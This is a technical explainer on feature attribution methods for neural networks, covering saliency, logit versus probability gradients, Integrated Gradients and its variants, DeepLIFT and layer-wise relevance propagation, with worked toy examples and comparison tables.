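The near-blank maps that *Null importance* found for correct predictions come from a case study on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The study used a small pretrained network and ten images of the digit 0, the five that the network rated most likely to be a 0 and the five it rated least likely. It traces the near-blank maps for the confident predictions to saturation in the network's final layer. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the image, still gave large scores for the same images, so the network was still using the pixels.

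The study rescaled each map to a variance of 1 before plotting it, which should make a faint map visible. The blank panels therefore suggest that rounding had removed all differences between pixels.

The paper also makes a broader argument, that attribution methods disagree because each has its own idea of an unimportant input. It calls such an idea a null, and distinguishes three that concern only the model's function:

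- **Global:** the output never depends on the input, whatever values the inputs take.
- **Local:** the output doesn't depend on the input anywhere in some neighbourhood of the current values.
- **Pointwise:** the derivative is zero at the current values.

Every global null is also a local null, and every local null is also a pointwise null, but the reverse isn't true. The input to function A at x = 1 is only a pointwise null, while the input to function B at x = 2 is a local null but not a global one. A saliency score of zero shows only that the input is a pointwise null.

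Other methods define irrelevance statistically. In the paper's analysis of 461 tumour samples, Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the predicted probability changed sharply with it. Knockoffs, a test of whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, found no evidence that beta-catenin did. Both results can be correct, because a model's prediction can depend on a feature that adds no further information.

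This argument explains A and B better than it explains the blank MNIST maps. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so in exact arithmetic its slope is never exactly zero. So in a two-class model, a pixel that changes the logit difference isn't a null of any of these three kinds, however confident the prediction, but its score is too small to see or store. Differentiating the logit would show how much of the blankness came from the final layer, but the case study doesn't include that comparison.

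### The logit and what all classes share

The usual remedy is to differentiate the logit, which comes before the softmax and so avoids its saturation. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to focus on the class itself. They were discussing a related technique, generating an image that maximises a class's score, and found that maximising the probability instead produced less distinct images.

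But a single logit has no fixed meaning in a softmax classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but can change any one logit's gradient arbitrarily. The next table shows three models with two input features. For any given input, all three models assign the same probability to cat, which is 0.88 when x₁ = 1.

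| Model | Cat logit | Dog logit | Gradient of cat logit | Gradient of cat logit minus dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2x₁ | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 5x₂ added to both | 2x₁ + 5x₂ | 5x₂ | (2, 5) | (2, 0) |
| 2x₁ subtracted from both | 0 | −2x₁ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

In the second model, x₂ has the highest score when the cat logit is used, although it has no effect on the classification. In the third, x₁ decides the classification but has a score of zero. Switching to the logit can therefore create a misleading zero as well as remove one.

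The cross-entropy loss does not determine this shared part, so two equally good training runs could end up with different ones. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a trained image network. Changing the shared part strongly distorted the Grad-CAM heatmaps made from logits but left those made from probabilities unchanged.

Unlike that deliberately altered network, ordinary networks often produce logit maps that look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a logit also carries information about what typical images of its class look like. They trained versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added penalty that either strengthened or weakened this information. To test the maps, they replaced the pixels that had the lowest gradient scores with the image's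 mean value and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Strengthening the information gave better maps by this test and weakening it gave worse ones, even though the network with the worse maps classified more accurately (74.87% against 72.20%).

The most awkward result for logit saliency came from using gradients from several networks to explain one standard network. Gradients from the network with the strengthened information identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. The paper advises against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. Its evidence supports caution about what a logit map describes, but it comes from small images and doesn't show that the shared part is large in most networks.

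The difference between two logits avoids both problems, because it doesn't saturate in the softmax and anything added to both logits cancels. It also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can be computed even when a model reports only those. The user has to choose the second class, and this choice can change which pixels matter, since the pixels that separate a cat from a dog may not be those that separate it from a car. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoid choosing a second class by subtracting the average over all classes, which also removes anything added to every logit.

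Differentiating a probability makes such comparisons automatically. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves for Grad-CAM that the probability's map is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps, with the same weights as in the formula above. In one of its examples, this prevents the map for another class from highlighting a boxer dog. However, the weights nearly vanish when the prediction is confident. Lerma and Lucas therefore generally favour probabilities but allow that logits may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients, including plain saliency.

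Measurements on trained networks don't settle which output is best to differentiate. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever an image contained a certain pattern, so they knew which pixels caused the prediction. For plain gradients and two related methods, logits located the pattern better than probabilities. When they instead restored the highest-scoring pixels to their original values and checked whether the false prediction disappeared, the better output varied by dataset. An output that contrasts the chosen class with the others did worse than the logit for these methods. The logit difference is still better defined, but this result is a reason not to assume it gives better maps in practice.

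### Zeros that a different output can't remove

Changing the output helps only if the zero gradient arises in a step after the new output. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network that computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), a version of B with two inputs. At (1, 1), y is 1 and both derivatives are zero, although the network has no softmax. Setting either input to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The plateau is inside the network, so the gradient is zero whether we differentiate y or a probability computed from it.

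If f has a derivative of zero at some input, so does any smooth function of f, because the chain rule multiplies by that zero. Switching from the probability to the logit difference therefore does not remove turning points. In the three-cluster example of Baehrens and colleagues, both peak at the same input, so both have a gradient of zero there.

A has its minimum at x = 1, where the derivative is zero whether we treat the output as a logit difference or pass it through the logistic function. Taking the square root doesn't help either, because it turns A into |x − 1|, which has a sharp turning point at x = 1 and therefore no derivative there.

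## Averaging gradients along a path from a baseline: Integrated Gradients

When a zero gradient at the input comes from the function itself, it can't show how a larger change to the input would affect the output, but gradients at other points may. In function B, the slope is 0 at x = 2 but 1 everywhere below x = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues used B to motivate Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients at many points between a baseline and the input. The method has four steps.

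1. Choose a baseline x′, such as a black image.
2. Mark evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, these points are copies of the image at increasing brightness.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each point, and average the derivatives for each input.
4. Multiply each average by the distance that input has moved, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

As the number of points grows, the average approaches an integral:

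IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is zero and the gradient is evaluated only at the input, the method reduces to gradient times input.

### Completeness and the other axioms

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is the completeness property. To see why, write the output along the path as g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, its slope is

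g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), or f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the Integrated Gradients scores, so they sum to f(x) − f(x′).

The argument requires a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere. ReLU networks meet this condition, but decision trees don't. A tree's output changes only in jumps, so every score would be zero.

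Plain gradients violate Sensitivity(a), but completeness guarantees it, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature's score must equal the whole change in output.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x − ReLU(x − 1) both compute min(x, 1). Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom because it uses only the function's gradients. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline through the network, can give different scores to equivalent networks.

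These axioms hold for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, not just the straight line. The paper justifies the straight line by symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms but give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x₁, the smaller value. Changing the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, and averaging over the two possible orders, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

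### The three functions

| Function and input | Baseline | Change in output | Average gradient | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B at 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B at 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C at (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C at (1, 1) | (0, 2) | −4 | (−2, 2) | (−2, −2) |

**A.** The derivative rises steadily from −2 at the baseline of 0 to 0 at the input, so its average is −1. The score is negative because moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output. The score depends on the baseline b and equals −(b − 1)². A baseline of 1 gives a score of 0 because it equals the input. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour.

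Half of the path from 0 to 2 lies on the slope and half on the plateau, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. With a baseline of 1, the whole path is flat, so the attribution is 0. Integrated Gradients can detect the effect of leaving a plateau only if the path starts beyond the plateau's edge.

**C.** The two inputs are equal at every point on the straight path from (0, 0), and both derivatives are zero there. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, however many steps it uses. These scores pass the completeness test because the output is 0 at both ends of the path, but so would any other pair of scores that sums to 0. For example, if a path raised x₁ first and then x₂, the output would rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, giving scores of 1 and −1.

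C gets non-zero scores when the baseline's inputs differ from each other. For a model that compares two sentences, a baseline of two blank sentences can therefore hide the comparison, and a mismatched pair may work better. However, the baseline (0, 1) still gives x₁ all the credit, because only x₁ changes along the path. Integrated Hessians addresses this by scoring pairs of inputs, using second derivatives averaged along paths.

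### Choosing the baseline and the number of steps

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores roughly divide up the output. The baseline should also contain no signal of its own. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it an elephant score of zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the attributions could reflect the change. The researchers suggest a black image or random noise as the baseline for images. For text they use embeddings of all zeros, which match no real word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

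Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, examples from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that authors should report the baseline and path along with the scores.

One objection is that a user can change the explanation by changing the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider some baseline unavoidable, because blaming a cause means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. This is a good reply if the scores are meant to measure contribution, and A's scores of −1 and 0 are each correct for their own baseline. The reply helps less when no input value represents absence, as with a patient's age or blood pressure.

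One can also average the scores over several baselines. For C, averaging over (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives each input a score of −0.5. Expected Gradients draws its baselines from the data, which avoids relying on a single arbitrary baseline but makes the scores depend on the chosen population.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, f(x) − f(x′), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise comparing the sum with this total and adding steps if the two aren't close.

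The result also depends on where in each step the gradient is evaluated. The original formula uses the end of each step, which for A gives −0.95 with 20 steps and −0.997 with 300. Using the middle gives exactly −1 with any number of steps. Individual scores can still be wrong when their sum is correct, because errors in the scores of different inputs can cancel.

Integrated Gradients has exposed faults in trained models. In a chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. In a model that classifies questions, they found that the name "charles" counted as evidence that a question was yes/no.

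### Steps where the output barely moves

On a perfectly flat plateau like B's, the extra steps add nothing. In a trained network, the output can be flat along the path even though the individual derivatives are large, because the slope g′(α) is a sum over all inputs, and its positive and negative terms can cancel. Each term still adds to the score of its own pixel, which can make the map noisy.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, give an example in which a logit rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. Most evenly spaced steps then fall where the output changes little. Their method, IDG, multiplies the gradient at each point by the slope of the output along the path:

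IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ · g′(α) dα

It also makes a preliminary pass to find where the output changes, and concentrates its steps there. On 5,000 photographs and three image networks, IDG beat Integrated Gradients and three of its variants in all twelve comparisons. One test restores pixels to a blurred image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures how quickly the class's probability recovers. On this test with ResNet101, IDG scored 0.592 and Integrated Gradients 0.498. In a separate comparison where both methods used evenly spaced steps, IDG scored 0.546 and Integrated Gradients 0.513, so a good part of the improvement came from where IDG places its steps.

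The weighting has a cost that these tests don't measure, because they use only the ranking of the pixels. For A, IDG gives +1.33 although the output falls, because the negative derivative is multiplied by a negative slope. For B it gives 2 although the output rises by 1. Walker and colleagues claim that IDG keeps completeness when the output never decreases, but B is such a function. (They also give 2 as the Integrated Gradients score for B, which should be 1.)

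A related method, *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023), avoids both errors by dividing the actual change in output at each step among the inputs in proportion to their squared derivatives. The scores then add up to the total change. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) retested IDGI and found that its advantage mostly held for MobileNetV2 and the ResNet family of image networks, but not for every method it was meant to improve. IDGI was also more sensitive to the step size. Its scores still depend on the baseline. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025), combining IDGI maps from six baselines, with more weight on the better ones, improved a pixel-deletion score by about 28% over a single baseline.

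*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) introduces ERIG, the newest method of this kind. ERIG also divides each change in output among the inputs, but with weights proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the derivative and τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the credit is spread. When the image changed slightly, ERIG's scores changed about 47 times less than those of the next-best method, but it was only comparable to IDGI in tests of whether high-scoring pixels affect the prediction.

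The formula suggests why. An input that the model ignores has a derivative of 0 and therefore a weight of exp(0) = 1, not 0. For f = x₁ with a second, ignored input and the recommended τ of 3, ERIG attributes 42% of the change in output to the ignored input. When all the squared derivatives are small compared with τ, every input gets nearly the same weight. The map is then stable almost regardless of what the model does, but the ranking of inputs stays close to IDGI's, and the prediction tests use only the ranking.

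The next table adds the function x₁ − x₂, whose two inputs have opposite effects, with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| Method | A from 0 | B from 0 | x₁ − x₂ from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −1 | 1 | 1 and −1 |
| IDG | 1.33 | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| IDGI | −1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| ERIG | −1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

The last column shows a problem with any method that weights steps by the change in output. The output of x₁ − x₂ stays at 0 along the path because two real contributions cancel. Integrated Gradients reports both correctly, but the other three methods discard them because they can't distinguish this cancellation from noise. In a photograph where some pixels count for a class and others count equally against it, reweighting could remove the evidence a user wants to see.

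Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, weight the path differently by averaging over baselines drawn from the path itself. Drawing them uniformly is equivalent to multiplying the gradient at each point by α, so points near the input count most. They prove that this cuts the variance caused by gradient noise to a third. But it halves the score of an input with a constant gradient, so the noise is slightly larger relative to the score. B scores 0.25 because the points that count most are on the plateau.

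### Paths through unfamiliar inputs

Another objection is that some points on the path are unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph at 5% brightness or a sentence whose embeddings are all scaled down to a twentieth of their length. The average includes the model's gradients at these points, even though those gradients may have little to do with how the model processes ordinary inputs.

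Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated this effect with functions of two inputs. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle while keeping the input being explained fixed and far from the bump. The two scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that input. Completeness doesn't prevent this because it fixes only their sum.

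Several methods therefore replace the straight line:

- **Guided IG** chooses a path that avoids points with large gradients.
- **Blur-IG** starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it.
- **Spectral IG**, from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), adds the dominant structures of the image first and fine detail later.
- **SAMP**, from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, searches for a path that concentrates the scores on a few pixels.

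SAMP shows how much freedom the choice of path allows. For C with a baseline of (0, 0), its criterion ranks changing one input at a time above changing both together, because scores of 1 and −1 are more spread out than two zeros. The two inputs have identical roles, but which one gets the positive score depends only on the order in which they change. Concentrated maps are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

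Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, follows a path through probability distributions. It starts with random values for every pixel, gradually narrows each pixel's distribution around its actual value, and attributes the change in the model's average output to the pixels. This resolves the valley-floor problem. With their settings for images, both inputs of C at (1, 1) score about −0.94, because the average output falls as each value becomes more certain. For x₁ − x₂, Reveal-IG still gives scores of 1 and −1.

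They compared these methods on 1,000 photographs using the network ResNet-50. The first two columns of the next table show the effect of restoring high-scoring pixels minus the effect of removing them, with pixels ranked either by the size of their scores or by positive scores only. The third column shows the share of positive scores that falls on the object, and the last shows how well the scores of random groups of pixels predict the effect of removing those groups. Higher values are better in every column.

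| Method | Ranked by size | Positive scores only | Share on object | Predicts removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.488 | −0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.505 | 0.014 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.579 | 0.036 |
| IDG | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.614 | 0.021 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
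| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |

Reveal-IG is the strongest candidate to succeed IDG, particularly where the sign of a score matters. It came first in all four tests on a second network, a vision transformer. But IDG still placed the largest share on the object in ResNet-50, and Myana and colleagues didn't include either method in their comparison, so no single method has clearly replaced the others. Even the best value in the last column, 0.080, is very low, which is a reason for caution about all of them.

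Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. It also still gives the model unfamiliar inputs, because it varies each pixel independently and its early samples look like static. Its advantage is that it averages over many samples, so any one unfamiliar input has less influence.

### Language models

Unfamiliar inputs are an especially clear problem in language models. Liu and colleagues compared the plain gradient norm, one of their Jacobian Scopes, with Integrated Gradients on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were predicting the last word of a story passage and completing an English translation of a German text. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero embeddings and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. A larger fall means the method found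 tokens that mattered more.

The plain gradient beat Integrated Gradients in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at about a twentieth of the cost. These are the average falls:

| Model | Story: gradient | Story: Integrated Gradients | Translation: gradient | Translation: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
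| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.64 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.34 |

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the sentence where the plain gradient had traced "liberal" to "Columbia". Integrated Gradients instead attributed "liberal" mostly to the first few tokens. Near the all-zero baseline, the gradients were very large and concentrated on those tokens, regardless of their meaning. This matches the attention sink, a known pattern in language models where much of the attention goes to the start of the text. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the highest scores.

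This is good evidence against the usual choice of a straight path from zero embeddings, but weaker evidence against path averaging in general. They used only 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so some of the shortfall could be integration error. They also scored each token by the norm of its Integrated Gradients values rather than their sum. The norm discards the signs, so the token scores no longer satisfy completeness. When they replaced tokens with a padding token instead of zeros, the largest gap in the table, for Gemma-3 1B on stories, disappeared (0.80 against 0.81), but the gradient still led on both LLaMA models.

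Two other Jacobian Scopes did better than the plain gradient in most settings by changing the output they differentiate. Fisher Scope uses the model's whole distribution over next tokens. The usual measure of how much a distribution has changed, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and never negative, so the unchanged input is a turning point, as in A, and every token's gradient is zero. Fisher Scope therefore uses the curvature, which for this measure requires only first derivatives of the network. It keeps only the curvature's most important direction, so one backward pass is enough. Temperature Scope differentiates a measure of the model's confidence. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the better of these two significantly outperformed both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The clear exception was translation with Gemma-3 4B, where Integrated Gradients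 did best.

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) addresses the problem of large gradients where the output doesn't change, which Nguyen calls "sensitivity without response". The method divides the probability of a predicted token among the model's layers. Its path starts from an average internal state and passes through the model's actual internal states at successive layers. It credits each step with the observed change in probability instead of multiplying gradients by distances, so a step with a large gradient but no change in output gets no credit.

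In one example, a LLaMA model answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi. The stretch up to layer 12 gets a score of 0.96 for the word "capital", and layer 16 gets 0.59 for the second half of "Hanoi". The scores add up exactly with any number of steps because the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the change in probability from the start to the end of each stretch. The calculation therefore no longer includes the path average.

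This works because each layer gets a single score. Scoring tokens would mean dividing each change in probability among them, and so choosing again between gradients, squared gradients and other weights. IG-Lens also omits any effect a layer has through the layers above it. Nguyen proposes testing the method by disabling the layers it identifies and measuring how far the probability falls, but has so far verified only that the scores add up.

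## Propagating differences from a reference input: DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients needs gradients at many points between a baseline and the input, while DeepLIFT compares only the two endpoints. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, called the reference, and records every unit's value both times. It then runs a backward pass like the one for gradients, but replaces each unit's derivative with its change in output divided by its change in input. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 and revised it a year later.

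### The Rescale rule

For a unit with a single input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule defines the multiplier as m = Δy/Δx. Here Δ means the value on the input minus the value on the reference. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each term is simply its weight. Multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives. If x affects z through several units yⱼ, then

m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z)

An input's score is its multiplier times its change, Δx. The scores add up to the change in output. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, and it is the same as completeness.

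The next table takes function B, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), through these steps for an input of 2 and a reference of 0.

| Unit | At reference | At input | Change | Multiplier | Derivative at input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | | |
| u = 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| r = ReLU(u) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f = 1 − r | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product of the three multipliers is −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5, and multiplying this by the change of 2 gives a score of 1. The derivatives differ from the multipliers only at the ReLU, where the derivative is zero, so their product is zero.

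We can treat squaring as one unit. As x goes from the reference of 0 to the input of 1, x − 1 rises from −1 to 0 and its square falls from 1 to 0, so the squaring unit's multiplier is −1. The subtraction has a multiplier of 1, so x gets a score of −1.

A and B have only one input, so completeness leaves only one possible score, the same as for Integrated Gradients.

**C.** The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0 at both the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), so the squaring unit's multiplier would be 0/0. When a unit's input is at or very near its reference value, Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary derivative instead. The derivative of a square is 0 at 0, so both inputs score 0.

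The rule does better on the two-input version of B, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), where it gives each input a score of 0.5.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input is 0 just below x = 10 but 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is only 0.1. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives that input a score of 0.1.

The user still has to choose the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image for handwritten digits. For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores across the copies.

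### Inputs that cancel: the RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule uses only the net change in a unit's input, so it can miss inputs that cancel each other. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that predicts heart attacks, ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). The first input stands for chest pain, and the second for pain that gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both are 1, the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. With a reference of (0, 0), Rescale, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all give both symptoms a score of 0, even though the output would be 0.9 without the second symptom.

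The RevealCancel rule splits the change in the unit's input into a positive part Δ⁺, here 0.9, and a negative part Δ⁻, here −1. It then averages the effect of adding the positive part first and adding it second:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δ⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δ⁻)]

where x⁰ is the unit's input at the reference. The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two parts. In the example, adding the positive part first raises the output by 0.9, and adding it second has no effect, so chest pain scores 0.45. The other symptom scores −0.45. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), computed as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Rescale gives the whole output to x₁, while RevealCancel gives each input ½.

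Both inputs to C still score zero. The parts entering the squaring unit are 1 and −1. Adding the positive part first raises the square from 0 to 1, but adding it second lowers the square from 1 to 0, so its average effect is 0. The same is true of the negative part. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) traces the main difference between the two rules to how they divide interactions between positive and negative inputs. C expands to x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂, whose terms are 1, 1 and −2 at (1, 1). RevealCancel splits the −2 interaction equally between the inputs, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0.

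Dejl and colleagues object that RevealCancel reports only half of the 0.9 that the second symptom suppresses. Their method, CAFE, keeps separate positive and negative scores for each input, which helps when a network compares inputs. Suppose a network computes |x₁ − x₂| as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 1), with CAFE's most sensitive setting, each input gets a positive score of 1 through one unit and a negative score of 1 through the other. Combining the two scores gives zero again, so the user has to look at them separately.

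Cancellation may be common. Dejl and colleagues found that on average 49% of the units in simple feed-forward networks, and 30% in transformers for tabular data, were inactive despite having non-zero inputs. They count all of these units as conflicts, which probably overstates the number, because a unit whose inputs all contribute negatively is inactive without any cancellation.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on 1,000 digit images by erasing up to 20% of the pixels in each to turn one digit into another. They chose which pixels to erase by the difference between each pixel's scores for the two digits. RevealCancel shifted the prediction furthest towards the new digit. Integrated Gradients did only about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that plateaus were rare in this network.

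In a second test, a network had to detect whether a simulated DNA sequence contained both of two patterns. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale occasionally missed one of them. RevealCancel fixed this when used in the fully connected layer, where each unit receives every output of the previous layer. It added noise when also used in the earlier, pattern-detecting layers. A detector that stays below its threshold may be responding only to chance resemblances, which RevealCancel can give credit to and Rescale ignores.

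### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it needs no reference input. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted to divide the prediction itself among the pixels. They rejected the gradient because its size is not directly related to the size of the prediction. The gradient can also point towards a nearby peak of the function instead of the boundary between classes.

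LRP gives the output unit a relevance equal to its value. Each unit then passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to their share of the sum entering the unit:

R(i←j) = (aᵢ · wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and zⱼ is the sum entering j, including j's bias (the constant a unit adds to its weighted inputs). A unit's relevance is the total it receives from the units above. Biases also receive a share of the relevance, but without them the total is the same in every layer, which Bach and colleagues call conservation.

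For example, 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) has an output of 9. The ReLU receives all 9. Its inputs contribute 2 and 1 to its sum of 3, so they receive 6 and 3. Gradient times input gives the same scores, and it does so for every ReLU network without biases:

1. Suppose that each unit j in some layer has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true of the output unit, where it says only that f = f × 1.
2. If unit j is an active ReLU, then aⱼ = zⱼ. The zⱼ in the rule cancels, and unit i receives aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ.
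3. If unit j is inactive, aⱼ is 0, so it has no relevance to pass on. The gradient through it is also 0.
4. Adding up what unit i receives gives aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ, by the chain rule. The same formula therefore holds one layer down, and so on to the inputs.

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that the equivalence also holds with biases, as long as zⱼ includes them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that computing the rule as gradient times input avoids dividing by values of zⱼ near zero.

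Measurements also show the equivalence. Dejl and colleagues compared the errors that different methods' scores made in predicting the effect of changing the inputs. For their feed-forward networks, LRP and gradient times input had identical errors, to every digit reported, on six of seven datasets. On HELOC, a set of credit applications, both had an error of 14.52 for small changes, compared with 13.81 for Integrated Gradients and for DeepLIFT with Rescale, and 11.89 for CAFE at its middle setting.

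LRP therefore has the same zeros as gradient times input:

| Function and input | Basic LRP | DeepLIFT, Rescale | DeepLIFT, RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.45 and −0.45 |

The DeepLIFT columns use a reference of zero. In row B, the output is 1 minus an inactive ReLU, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance. In the other three rows, the output is 0, so there is no relevance to distribute.

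The basic rule can do better than the gradient when a network uses other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP replaces each derivative with the ratio f(z)/z. For tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 5 the derivative is only 0.00018, but the ratio is 0.2, so LRP still passes relevance through the saturated unit. The ratio is unsuitable for functions that are not 0 at z = 0. For the logistic function it is about 50 at z = 0.01, and Ancona and colleagues found that such large values concentrated the scores on a few inputs.

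Later rules mostly change how a unit divides its relevance among its inputs. They give these results for ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), where the output is 1:

| Rule | Change to the basic rule | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 2 | −1 |
| ε, with ε = 0.1 | Adds a small amount to the size of zⱼ | 1.82 | −0.91 |
| γ, with γ = 0.25 | Increases positive weights by a quarter | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| αβ, with α = 1 and β = 0 | Uses only positive contributions | 1 | 0 |

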